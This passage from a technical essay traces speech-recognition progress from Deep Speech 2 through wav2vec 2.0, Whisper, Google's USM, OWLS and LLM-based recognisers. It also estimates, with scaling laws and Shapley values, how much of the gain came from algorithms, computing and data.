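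*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2015) used a simpler recogniser and far more speech. The network processed sound through convolutional and recurrent layers and output letters. An n-gram language model still helped choose between possible transcripts. Because the design contained so little knowledge of English, Baidu could use nearly the same network for Mandarin by changing the outputs to several thousand Chinese characters. The company had about 12,000 hours of transcribed English and 9,400 hours of Mandarin.

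To measure the value of this data, the researchers trained one 68-million-parameter design on different fractions of the English set and tested it on ordinary and noisy recordings.

| Training speech | WER, ordinary speech | WER, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 hours | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 hours | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 hours | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 hours | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 hours | 8.46% | 13.59% |

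On ordinary speech, the first tenfold increase in data removed 53% of the errors, and the second removed 39% of those that remained. Between 1,200 and 12,000 hours, each doubling cut errors by about 14%. The network stayed the same, so the gains came from the data and the computing needed to process it. A pass through 100 times as much speech takes 100 times as many operations.

Baidu put the computing for one training run at tens of exaflops, which here means more than 10¹⁹ operations in total. The training formula gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for one pass through 12,000 hours of speech with 68 million parameters, so 10 to 20 passes would take about 2 to 4 × 10¹⁹. The true number differs somewhat because the network merges neighbouring frames early and its convolutional layers reuse their weights. If training the 2011 Switchboard network took ten passes, Deep Speech 2 needed about a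 hundred times as much computing four years later.

A single graphics processor would have taken three to six weeks for such a run. Baidu's software ran 16 of them at a combined rate of about 50 trillion operations a second, which cut training to three to five days. The researchers could test a new idea at full size in less than a week. The Berkeley group had waited three weeks to train a network with less than a twentieth as many parameters on about a hundredth as much speech.

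## Self-supervised and weakly supervised models

Deep Speech 2 learned from about 12,000 hours of transcribed English, far more than most laboratories could obtain. From about 2020, developers found ways to use much larger collections without careful transcripts. Self-supervised training uses recordings with no transcripts, and weakly supervised training uses recordings with imperfect transcripts collected from the web. The resulting models make far fewer errors on unfamiliar kinds of speech and cover many more languages. For English, however, even larger networks and more data now help only a little.

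### wav2vec 2.0

By 2012, pretraining on untranscribed speech seemed to add little when transcripts were plentiful. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at Facebook made it much more useful by giving the network a harder task, identifying missing stretches of speech.

A convolutional network first turns the raw sound wave into a sequence of latent vectors, which are lists of numbers that the network learns to compute. It produces one vector about every 20 milliseconds, and each covers 25 milliseconds of sound. The training program then hides about half of the vectors by picking 6.5% of the positions at random and masking ten vectors in a row starting at each. Because these stretches can overlap, the average gap lasts about 300 milliseconds, long enough to hide a short word.

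A transformer, which can combine information from every position in the recording, processes the masked sequence and outputs a guess c for each gap. Another part of the network converts each original vector into a quantised vector q by choosing one entry from each of two lists of 320, which limits q to 102,400 possible values.

The transformer's guess should resemble the true q more than it resembles 100 distractors, which are quantised vectors from other masked positions in the same recording. The contrastive loss measures how badly it does:

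loss = −log [ exp(s(c, q)/κ) / Σ exp(s(c, q′)/κ) ].

Here s is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1, and κ is 0.1. The sum covers all 101 candidates. If all candidates have the same similarity, the true one has a probability of 1/101 and the loss is 4.6. Suppose training raises the similarity of the true vector to 0.8 and leaves every distractor at 0.2. The true vector then adds exp(8), or about 2,981, to the sum, and the distractors together add 100 × exp(2), or about 739. The probability of the right choice rises to 80%, and the loss falls to 0.22.

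All the candidates have the same speaker and microphone, so neither helps much in finding the right one. A second term in the loss rewards the network for using all the entries in its lists about equally often.

After pretraining, the developers add an output layer for letters and fine-tune the model on transcribed speech with CTC. The table gives results on LibriSpeech, which has a clean part and a harder one. For every row except the last, the developers pretrained the model on 53,200 hours of audiobooks.

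| Transcribed speech | WER, clean part | WER, harder part |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| 1 hour | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 10 hours | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 hours | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 960 hours | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 960 hours, no pretraining | 2.1% | 4.6% |

Ten minutes of transcripts amounted to only 48 recordings. A hybrid of a deep network and an HMM had error rates of 5.8% and 18.6% after training on 100 hours, which is 600 times as much transcribed speech. But wav2vec 2.0 also used a transformer language model trained on a large text collection. With a smaller version of the network, replacing this language model with an n-gram raised the ten-minute WER on clean speech from 6.9% to 9.1%.

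With all 960 hours of transcripts, pretraining reduced errors by 14% on the clean part and 28% on the harder one. Noisy student training, in which one recogniser transcribes new speech and a second learns from those transcripts, did about as well with the same recordings, with error rates of 1.7% and 3.4%. The clearest advantage of wav2vec 2.0 therefore came when few transcripts were available.

The larger network had 317 million parameters, and pretraining it on the 53,200 hours took 128 Nvidia V100 graphics processors 5.2 days. It processed about 1.6 million hours of speech over about 30 passes. At 49 vectors a second, the training formula gives about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 20 times the estimate for Deep Speech 2. The Berkeley group's SPERT-II would have needed about 5,000 years for the same computation. The method is an algorithmic gain in that it needs fewer transcripts, but it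 uses a great deal of computing to make up for them.

HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) sorts the frames of speech into clusters before training. The network then predicts the cluster of each masked frame instead of picking the right vector from a set of distractors.

### Whisper

OpenAI instead trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of web audio that already had transcripts. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) used a standard transformer so that design changes would not confound their results. The encoder turns 30 seconds of sound into a sequence of vectors. The decoder writes the transcript piece by piece from those vectors and the text so far, so it also serves as a language model.

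Most of the preparation went into the data. Many transcripts on the web are the output of other recognisers, so the developers filtered out text with signs of machine transcription, such as all capitals or no commas. They also checked that the language of each transcript matched the speech. After training a first model, they inspected the sources on which it made the most errors and removed the worst. The final collection included 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English and 125,000 hours of foreign speech with English translations.

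The largest model has 1,550 million parameters. Its first version processed about 270 million segments of 30 seconds each. The encoder holds roughly half of the parameters and handles 50 positions per second of audio, so training took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, not counting the decoder. The version in the published results, Large V2, made 2.5 times as many passes through the data, which took about 5 × 10²¹ operations on the same basis. That is more than 100 times the estimate for Deep Speech 2.

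Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on datasets outside its training data. For one comparison, they chose a wav2vec 2.0 model that matched Whisper's WER on clean LibriSpeech.

| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper Large V2 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Common Voice, volunteers reading sentences | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 28.3% | 13.8% |
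| CallHome telephone calls | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |

On 13 test sets other than clean LibriSpeech, Whisper made on average 55% fewer errors than the wav2vec model. The wav2vec model ran without a separate language model, which exaggerates the difference. Whisper's developers also wrote their scoring rules after looking at cases where the usual rules penalised Whisper for harmless differences in style. Neither advantage seems large enough to explain a two- to threefold difference in error rates.

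The variety of the training speech probably matters most, because even the smallest Whisper model, with only 39 million parameters, was robust. Its WER on clean LibriSpeech was 6.7%, yet on other recordings it roughly matched the best model trained on LibriSpeech alone. Specialised training still helped. IBM's 2015 system, trained on similar calls, reached a WER of 8.0% on Switchboard, while Whisper reached 13.8% seven years later with far more computing.

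The developers trained a medium-sized Whisper model on fractions of the full dataset to measure the effect of dataset size. The English figures are averages over 12 test sets.

| Training speech | WER, English | WER, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 hours | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 hours | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 hours | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 hours | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 hours | 10.9% | 36.4% |
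| 681,070 hours | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The first fourfold increase in data cut English errors by 53%, the next cut them by 24%, and the last, of more than twelvefold, cut them by only 9%. Over the same steps, errors in the multilingual test fell by 39%, 36% and 20%, so more data kept helping there for longer. Similarly, larger networks kept improving speech recognition in other languages, translation and language identification, but brought diminishing returns in English.

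Radford and colleagues suggested that the flattening occurred either because the models were too small and had trained too briefly to benefit from so much data, or because recognition was approaching the limit of what more data could achieve. In a test on 25 recordings, professional transcribers had an error rate only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's, which fits the second explanation. But the 2026 leaders of the Open ASR Leaderboard have error rates about two points below that of Whisper large-v3, so the limit for English was not as close as the flattening suggested.

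### Google's Universal Speech Model

*Google USM* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches on a larger scale. It pretrained a network with 2 billion parameters on 12 million hours of untranscribed YouTube audio in more than 300 languages. It then trained the network on 90,000 hours of audio with transcripts uploaded by YouTube users, and on another 100,000 hours of American English transcribed by an earlier recogniser. An optional middle stage also used 28 billion sentences of text.

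For pretraining, the developers chose a simpler method than wav2vec 2.0. The program multiplies the features of each frame by a fixed table of random numbers and finds the closest random code vector. The network must predict that code for the masked frames. Since the codes never change, the network cannot learn to use only a few of them. At 600 million parameters, this method did about as well as a rival that learned its codes, but it improved more when the network grew to 2 billion parameters. Its advantage therefore depends on scale, though part of it may come from the rival's unstable training at the larger size.

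| Test | Whisper's best result | Universal Speech Model's best result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, American English | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| YouTube, 18 languages | 27.8% | 18.7% |
| Interviews in African American English | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Seven public English collections | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| FLEURS, 62 languages | 36.6% | 12.5% |

Google's model was trained on YouTube data, so the first two results favour it. The other three are fairer, because the developers kept those collections out of the training data for this comparison. Google's model made 9 to 15% fewer errors on the English collections. The gap is much larger on FLEURS, a set of read sentences, partly because Whisper produced text that nobody had spoken in languages for which it had little training data. Its WER in Shona, for example, was 121%.

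Google used 3,500 hours of American English with human transcripts, while Whisper used more than 400,000 hours. Pretraining and machine-made transcripts evidently replaced much of the human transcription. In *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023), Meta reported that its self-supervised system, MMS, performed competitively with Google's on FLEURS while using a simpler output stage without a built-in language model.

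### Power laws and floors

Several groups have measured how speech errors fall as data, networks or computing grow. They usually fit a power law,

error = a × D^(−b),

where D is the amount of data and b is the exponent. A tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by 10^(−b), whatever the starting amount. A larger exponent means that more data helps more.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how error fell with more training data, using up to 11,940 hours of Baidu's speech data and enlarging the networks along with the data. Character error rate, which is like WER but counts letters, fell with an exponent of 0.299, so ten times as much data halved the errors (10^(−0.299) is 0.50). Networks that stayed small stopped benefiting from more data, at about 170 hours for one with 1.7 million parameters and about 860 hours for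 one with 6 million. The whole study, which also covered translation, text and images, used about 50 years of GPU time.

A power law on its own would eventually bring errors close to zero. In practice, some errors remain however much data a developer adds, because the speech is unclear or the official transcripts are wrong. The fuller formula adds a floor:

error = floor + a × D^(−b).

More training data reduces only the part of the WER above the floor. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 12%, the floor is 4%, and the exponent is 0.3. Ten times as much data halves the 8 points above the floor to 4, so the WER falls to 8%.

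| Training data | WER with no floor | WER with a 4% floor | Reduction from the last tenfold increase, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 12% | 12% | – |
| 10 times | 6% | 8% | 33% |
| 100 times | 3% | 6% | 25% |
| 1,000 times | 1.5% | 5% | 17% |

Whisper's six English results have this shape, and a curve with a floor of 9.5% and an excess above it that halves each time the data doubles fits them all to within 0.4 points. But that floor comes from one medium-sized network, trained in one way and tested on one group of recordings. Later systems outperformed Whisper, which suggests that developers can lower such a floor by changing the network, the training or the data, so a fitted floor is weak evidence about how accurate speech recognition can become.

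In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) at Amazon trained networks to predict upcoming frames of sound, using between 134 and 23,000 hours of untranscribed voice commands. They therefore measured prediction loss rather than WER. Reducing this loss by 5% took 14 times as much data or about 25 times as many parameters, which correspond to scaling exponents of 0.019 and 0.016.

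They also measured the effect of computing on only the loss above the floor. The exponent was 0.197 for transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs, so halving this excess loss took about 34 times as much computing with a transformer and 64 times as much with an LSTM. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the transformer improved more as it grew, as it did in the language model experiments discussed earlier.

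Droppo and Elibol's result conflicts with a conclusion by Hestness and colleagues. In all four fields that Hestness's group studied, a better design lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper, so they suggested that researchers could compare designs on small data sets, with little computing. If so, a field short of computing could still recognise its best methods. But in Droppo and Elibol's study, small experiments would have favoured the LSTM. The two studies varied different things and measured different errors, and Hestness's group did not test transformers on speech, so both findings may be right for the designs they covered.

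### OWLS, up to 18 billion parameters

The largest public experiment on scaling speech models comes from Carnegie Mellon and Nvidia. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained 13 Whisper-type models, with 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, on up to 360,000 hours of public speech in 150 languages. They varied only the amount of data or the size of the network.

Within each language, error rates closely followed a power law in the number of parameters. The amount of training speech in a language predicted its error rate much less well, partly because languages differ in how closely spelling follows pronunciation. Spanish and Italian, whose spelling follows it closely, needed less data than English or French.

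On six English test sets, the average WER fell from 12.1% to 6.3% as the network grew from 0.25 to 9 billion parameters. Most of this gain came by 2 billion parameters. The figures imply an exponent of about 0.26 up to that size and only 0.08 from 2 to 9 billion. This much flattening suggests that WER on English has a floor, which Chen and colleagues' formula omits, or that the largest networks needed different training settings. In the 50 languages with the least data, growth from 1 to 9 billion parameters still cut the average WER from 59% to 45%.

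Doubling the network again, from 9 billion to 18 billion parameters, improved results little. On four tests in Mandarin, English, Japanese and Korean, only the Korean result improved. Doubling the training data as well changed the results by at most 0.3 points.

More data of the same kind also stopped helping fairly soon. Increasing the training data for a 1-billion-parameter network from 22,000 to 180,000 hours left its results in Korean, Polish and Dutch almost unchanged. Adding another 180,000 hours from YouTube improved all three. That step added nearly 11,000 hours of Korean, so quantity alone could explain the improvement in that language. It added only about 70% more Dutch speech, which supports the researchers' view that the improvement came from variety.

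Larger networks seem to be better mainly at modelling language. Chen and colleagues rescored Chinese and Japanese transcripts so that any spelling of the right sounds counted as correct. By that measure, small models were already good and larger ones were little better. Under normal scoring, which requires the right characters, larger models were much better. In Taiwanese Mandarin, the character error rate fell from 50.2% at 0.25 billion parameters to 18.7% at 18 billion.

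Another of their tests compared widening the beam search with enlarging the network, at roughly equal computing. The 0.25-billion model with a beam of ten had a WER of 8.3% on the harder part of LibriSpeech, and the 9-billion model with no beam had 4.5%. Woszczyna had cut errors in the 1990s by widening the beam, but by 2025 a larger network was a better use of the same operations, provided that the developer could pay to train it.

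### Gains from methods, size and data

A few of these experiments separate the effect of a new method from the effect of size or data. The first three rows below use 100 hours of transcripts and the harder part of LibriSpeech. The next three give the Universal Speech Model's character error rate on 102 languages.

| Change | Kind of change | Error before | Error after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
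| Noisy student training to small wav2vec 2.0 | Method | 8.6% | 6.3% | 27% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 95 to 317 million parameters | Size | 6.3% | 5.0% | 21% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 960 to 53,200 hours of untranscribed speech | Data | 5.0% | 4.0% | 20% |
| Universal Speech Model, 0.6 to 2 billion parameters | Size | 9.5% | 7.9% | 17% |
| Universal Speech Model, 513 more languages in pretraining | Data | 7.9% | 7.4% | 6% |
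| Universal Speech Model, 16 sets of random codes instead of one | Method | 7.4% | 6.9% | 7% |
| OWLS, 0.25 to 9 billion parameters, English | Size | 12.1% | 6.3% | 48% |

The first row is the least reliable, because the two systems also differed in their networks and language models. The other rows are controlled or nearly controlled comparisons. In Google's case, increasing the model's size contributed more than adding codes, but it more than tripled the number of parameters, while the additional codes required little extra computation. Adding the 513 languages reduced errors by 6%, although they made up less than 1% of the pretraining audio, so the choice of data can matter as much as a new method.

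Whisper is harder to classify because its network was a standard design, so its robustness came from data and computing, but OpenAI's filters for bad transcripts also count as a method. Noisy student training and the random codes are inventions too, useful mainly to developers who can process very large amounts of untranscribed speech.

Methods have continued to improve while computing has been plentiful. Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 made 19% fewer errors than Whisper large-v3 on the Open ASR Leaderboard, with about 600 million parameters, fewer than half as many as Whisper. This is an algorithmic gain in decoding, since Parakeet is more accurate and takes less computing to run. The comparison is weaker evidence of an algorithmic gain in training, because Parakeet may have had better data and handles only English, while Whisper covers about a hundred languages. Even developers with large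 clusters had a reason to make recognisers smaller, since a service that transcribes millions of hours pays for every operation.

### Recognisers built on language models

Several of the leading systems of 2025 and 2026, including Nvidia's Canary Qwen and IBM's Granite Speech, attach a speech encoder to a large language model. The encoder turns the recording into vectors that resemble the language model's representation of text, and the language model then writes the transcript. Stronger language models were already the largest source of improvement in IBM's 2015 system.

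Such models can need less speech for training. IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 was trained on about a quarter as much speech as the first Whisper, and it had a lower WER than Whisper on the leaderboard. But its language model had already been trained on a very large collection of text, so it did not necessarily use less data and computing in total. *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025) takes the power law with a floor as its starting point for recognisers of this kind. It also cites earlier work in which character errors followed a power law when researchers enlarged a language model that rescored a recogniser's output.

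Meta used a similar decoder to add languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier recogniser had supported. Meta kept the wav2vec 2.0 pretraining method from 2020 but enlarged the network to 7 billion parameters, 22 times the size of the original large model. It also released versions with as few as 300 million parameters for low-power devices.

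Much of the work was collecting speech. Meta paid local organisations to recruit and record native speakers, and published a collection that covers more than 300 languages, with an average of ten hours each. For many of these languages, it was the first such collection. Keren and colleagues think researchers had neglected them partly because doing well in them does little to improve a system's ranking on the standard benchmarks.

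One version can transcribe a language that was not in its training data. The user supplies a few recordings with transcripts, and the model uses them as examples without further training. Accuracy is lower than for languages with proper training data, but adding a language this way doesn't require expertise or a large computer.

Earlier results from OWLS suggest that this ability depends on model size. Chen and colleagues gave their models up to three transcribed examples of Quechua, an Andean language that was not in the training data. The 9-billion-parameter model's character error rate fell from 38.3% with no examples to 27.4% with three. Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer did no better with three examples than with two, and none got below 31%.

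### Hannun's forecasts for 2030

Awni Hannun, who had helped build Baidu's Deep Speech, published predictions in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021), a year before Whisper appeared. He attributed the progress of the 2010s to exponential growth in computing and data, and to better algorithms. He expected accuracy to improve less dramatically in the following decade.

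His prediction that self-supervised pretraining would become standard has partly come true. Google and Meta built their largest multilingual systems on it, but Whisper, which became the usual open model, does not use it. He also worried that only the richest laboratories could afford such research. Training is still expensive, though the OWLS group never used more than 48 graphics processors at once, even for what was then the largest known speech model.

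Hannun thought researchers would stop publishing papers about small improvements in WER on common benchmarks, possibly well before 2030. Interest in Switchboard and LibriSpeech has declined, but companies still compete for tenths of a point on leaderboards that average several newer tests. He was right that WER would become a poor guide to usefulness, since systems with a low WER still make errors on phone numbers and file paths.

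He also predicted that most recognition would happen on users' devices, and that sparse networks, in which most connections are zero and need no computation, would be the most promising way to achieve this. Small models have made the first prediction more plausible. But models have become smaller mostly through better designs and training, and Whisper, Google's model, OWLS and Omnilingual ASR all use ordinary dense networks.

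Another forecast was that recognisers would pass a network of alternative transcripts to other programs, so that a voice assistant could take the uncertainty into account. The leading designs instead combine the recogniser and the language model in a single system, which partly serves the same purpose.

Hannun's forecast about voice assistants has been his least accurate so far. He expected only incremental progress by 2030, because assistants could not hold a conversation or answer questions on a wide range of subjects. Large language models have since learned to do both, mostly through training on text.

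## Dividing the gains between algorithms, computing and data

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of the progress in speech recognition is due to algorithms, so the shares below are new calculations from published error rates. By these calculations, the switch from Gaussian mixture models (GMMs) to deep networks accounts for 55 to 82% of the gain for telephone speech around 2011, and extra training speech accounts for the rest. But the networks also used far more computing, and if computing counts as a separate factor, the algorithmic share could be half as large or smaller.

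The nearest attempt at an estimate is a project by Peñaloza on the Effective Altruism Forum. He collected results from about 170 studies of speech recognisers from 2016 to 2023, and hoped to relate their error rates to computing and network size. Most of the studies did not report the computing they used or enough detail to estimate it, so he could only track how word error rates changed over time. On the harder part of LibriSpeech, his linear fit to 48 models shows the error rate falling by one percentage point every ten months, but date explains only 35% of the variation. His fit for the clean part has the same coefficients as his fit for a Mandarin test, so at least one of them is probably a mistake. A trend over time also combines the effects of new methods, faster machines and more speech data.

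### The standard method

For images and text, researchers have fitted a formula to many published systems. It predicts accuracy from training compute, the amount of data and the date. The date stands for better methods, because a later system that does better with the same compute and data must have improved in some other way.

The next step is to express the effect of the date as an equivalent amount of computing. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the computing needed for a given accuracy in image classification halved about every nine months. Three years contain four such periods, so a 2015 network would match a 2012 network that had used 16 (2⁴) times as much computing. This figure is very uncertain, because their 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4 to 25 months, which implies a three-year gain of between 2.7 and 512 times.

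A simpler method is to pick one level of accuracy and compare how much computing old and new systems need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown, whose work Erdil and Besiroglu discuss, found that newer systems needed 44 times less computing to match AlexNet's accuracy. New methods look unimportant if old systems can reach the target with a little more computing, but seem to account for all the progress if the target is so hard that old systems may never reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the choice of target could change the estimated pace of progress about tenfold.

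To divide the improvement from an old system to a new one among computing, data and methods, a researcher starts with the old system and replaces each factor in turn with the new system's. Each replacement changes the predicted accuracy by an amount that depends on the order of the replacements. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over all six possible orders. The idea comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a group's winnings among its members.

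Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide the gains in image classification, and the share they attributed to algorithms ranged from 25 to 71%. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a very large transformer, they attributed 42% of the gains to algorithms, 44% to computing and 15% to data. For text, *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed only 5 to 40% to algorithms and 60 to 95% to computing and data together. These estimates cover systems up to about 2023 and may not hold for current models.

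### A two-by-two division on Hub5'00

Speech recognition has too few published computing figures to fit a formula, but four error rates are enough to divide a gain between two factors. The table gives the WER on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00 for two kinds of acoustic model, each with two amounts of speech.

| Acoustic model | 309 hours | About 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GMM | 23.6% | 17.1% |
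| Deep network | 16.1% | 13.1% |

The total gain is the fall from 23.6% to 13.1%, which in logarithms is ln(23.6/13.1), or 0.589. Changing the method first and then adding data gives

method: ln(23.6/16.1) = 0.382, data: ln(16.1/13.1) = 0.206.

Adding the data first gives

data: ln(23.6/17.1) = 0.322, method: ln(17.1/13.1) = 0.266.

The method therefore accounts for 65% of the gain in the first order and 45% in the second. Its Shapley value is the average, 55%, which leaves 45% for data. When the gain is measured in percentage points, the average is also 55%, but the two orders are further apart, at 71% and 38%.

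The arithmetic is correct for either order, so someone could pick the first to show that algorithms mattered most or the second to favor data. The average is a reasonable compromise, but it does not correspond to any particular sequence of events. Laboratories had collected about 2,000 hours of telephone speech by 2004, before anyone trained deep networks on it, so the order that puts data first is closer to what happened.

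The four figures also aren't directly comparable. Saon and colleagues list the 13.1% for a different system built by Seide's group, trained on Switchboard, Fisher and other speech of unstated length. The GMM with a WER of 17.1% adapted to each speaker and decoded each recording several times, while the one with 23.6% did neither. Part of the gain attributed to data therefore came from better methods.

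### Four results from one laboratory

Chen, Eversole and colleagues (2012) provide a better comparison in *Pipelined Back-Propagation for Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. Like Seide's group, they worked mainly at Microsoft. They changed only the acoustic model, and every system decoded each recording once, without adapting to the speaker. The paper also gives results on part of the government's 2003 telephone test.

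| Acoustic model | Hub5'00, 309 hours | Hub5'00, 2,000 hours | 2003 test, 309 hours | 2003 test, 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | 23.6% | 21.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% |
| Deep network | 15.8% | 14.4% | 18.9% | 15.6% |

With 2,000 hours of speech, the GMM had a WER of 21.7%, compared with 17.1% for the system that adapted to speakers and used several passes. If the two systems were otherwise alike, the extra speech accounts for only about a quarter of the fall from 23.6% to 17.1%, and speaker adaptation and the additional passes account for the rest. Counting only that quarter as a gain from data considerably changes the division between data and algorithms.

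| Figures used | Method's share if changed first | Method's share if changed second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub5'00, mixed systems | 65% | 45% | 55% |
| Hub5'00, one laboratory | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 2003 test, one laboratory | 66% | 69% | 67% |

In one laboratory's results, the order of the steps hardly matters, because the network removed about a third of the errors with either amount of speech. The choice of test matters more. Data accounts for 18% of the gain on Hub5'00 and 33% on the Fisher part of the 2003 test, probably because the extra speech also came from the Fisher collection.

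The network's share also depends on which GMM is used. When Chen and colleagues added fMPE, IBM's method of correcting the features, to the GMM trained on 2,000 hours, its WER on Hub5'00 fell to 19.6%. Using that figure lowers the network's share to 72%, but it again counts a gain from a better method as a gain from data, since the smaller GMM did not use fMPE. Chen and colleagues say fMPE is arguably similar in structure to a layer of a neural network.

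Another way to measure the network's advantage is by how much speech the GMM would have needed to match it. On the 2003 test, increasing the GMM's training data from 309 to 2,000 hours cut its errors by 16%. If more data had kept helping at the same rate, the GMM would have needed about 16,000 hours to match the network trained on 309 hours. On Hub5'00, where the extra speech cut the GMM's errors by only 8%, the same calculation gives 2.3 million hours. Both figures are extrapolated from two points, so neither is a forecast. The huge difference between them shows how unstable such estimates become when the older method gains little from more data.

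### Computing as part of the method

Both calculations treat the "deep network" as only a change of method, but it also took much more computing to train. Chen and colleagues report how long each version took to train on 309 hours of speech with one graphics processor.

| Network | Training time | WER on Hub5'00 | Fewer errors than the GMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,304 output states | 5.4 days | 17.1% | 28% |
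| 32,000 output states | 11.5 days | 16.4% | 31% |
| Same, with frame labels updated by the network | 19.8 days | 15.8% | 33% |

Their timings imply that the first run made about seven passes through the speech, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the same speed, the run of 19.8 days took about 8 × 10¹⁷. Training the GMM took about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations by the counting method used earlier, not including discriminative training. The network with a WER of 15.8% therefore used roughly 160 times as much computing as the GMM.

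To separate computing from method, one would need results for a GMM with the network's computing and for a network with the GMM's computing.

| Acoustic model, 309 hours | GMM's computing | 160 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| GMM | 23.6% | probably about 23.6% |
| Deep network | unknown | 15.8% |

The top right entry is a fairly safe guess. Chen and colleagues had already chosen the numbers of states and bell curves that worked best for the GMM, so a larger one would probably not have been more accurate. The missing result for the network matters much more. If a network using as much computing as the GMM had a WER of 20%, the Shapley value would assign 71% of the gain to the method and 29% to computing. If it only equalled the GMM, at 23.6%, neither the new method nor the extra computing would have helped without the other, and the Shapley value would assign half to each.

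In the second case, the method's share of the total improvement on Hub5'00 would fall from 82% to about 41%. Computing's share would also be about 41%, and data's would stay at 18%. If the network did worse than the GMM at the lower budget, the method's share would be smaller than computing's.

Berkeley's 1998 network suggests this is possible. It took about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, close to the GMM's budget here, and the recogniser that used it made about 50% more errors than Cambridge's GMM system on broadcast news. But the network had only one hidden layer, and the two recognisers differed in many other ways, so a small deep network might have done better.

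The share for data also includes some computing. Going from 309 to 2,000 hours took about 12 times as many operations for the GMM, which also used more bell curves, and about three times as many for the network. Fully dividing the gains among method, computing and data would require eight results, one for each combination of old and new, and no laboratory has published them.

### Training compute from GMMs to Whisper

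This difficulty is much greater over longer periods. The table gives rough training compute for systems since the late 1990s, calculated with the formulas used earlier. The GMM figures assume 20 rounds of training, and the figure for Whisper leaves out its decoder. Any figure in the table could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

| System | Date | Hours of speech | Training operations |
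|---|---|---|---|
| Large GMM system | about 1998 | 142 | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Berkeley's largest network | 1998 | 142 | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Microsoft GMM, smaller training set | 2011 | 309 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Microsoft GMM, larger training set | 2012 | 2,000 | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Microsoft deep network, 45 million parameters | 2011 | 309 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Microsoft deep network, 156 million parameters | 2012 | 2,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |
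| Deep Speech 2 | 2015 | 12,000 | 2 to 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 2020 | 53,200 (untranscribed) | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Whisper Large V2 | 2022 | 680,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |

From the 1998 GMM to Whisper, training compute grew about 5.6 million-fold, doubling roughly every 13 months. The amount of speech grew 4,800-fold, and operations per hour of speech grew about 1,200-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the growth in computing therefore came from processing more speech. An analyst who gives data and computing separate shares has to decide where to count this overlap.

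The Microsoft systems allow the two-by-two calculation because they share a test and most of their other components. Experiments that train one network on different amounts of speech, such as those by Baidu and OpenAI, show the combined effect of data and the computing needed to process it. Neither comparison covers the whole period from 1998 to 2022. That would require training a GMM with Whisper's computing, or a transformer with the computing available in 1998, and testing both on the same recordings.

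If computing grew 5.6 million-fold, algorithms would account for most of the total gain only if better methods made each operation as effective as more than 5.6 million earlier ones. For text, the estimated algorithmic gain from 2012 to 2023 is 22,000-fold. If speech algorithms had improved by that much from 1998 to 2022, they would account for 39% of the total gain.

But a GMM might never match Whisper on varied recordings, however much computing it had. The equivalent gain would then be infinite, and the algorithmic share would be 100%. At an error rate that GMMs could reach, the gain would be finite and might be small. The algorithmic share for the whole period therefore depends on the chosen error rate, as it did in the image experiments.

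### Fixed and scale-dependent gains in language models

Experiments on language models show that an algorithmic gain can depend strongly on computing. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Olin College trained small transformers, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more computing the older versions needed to reach the same accuracy.

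They tested five kinds of component, including the optimiser, which decides how to change the weights during training, and the method the network uses to track word order. Most changes saved less than half of the computing. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from an LSTM to a transformer, predicted that the full set would make training 21.7 times more efficient, but a direct test found only a 7.9-fold gain. Improvements can overlap, so combining results from separate papers can overstate their total effect. The accuracy gains in speech recognition before deep learning also overlapped, since several compensated for the same false assumption about frames.

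The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computing. By contrast, undoing four later improvements to the transformer hardly changed how quickly it improved with more computing, so those improvements gave roughly the same saving at every size.

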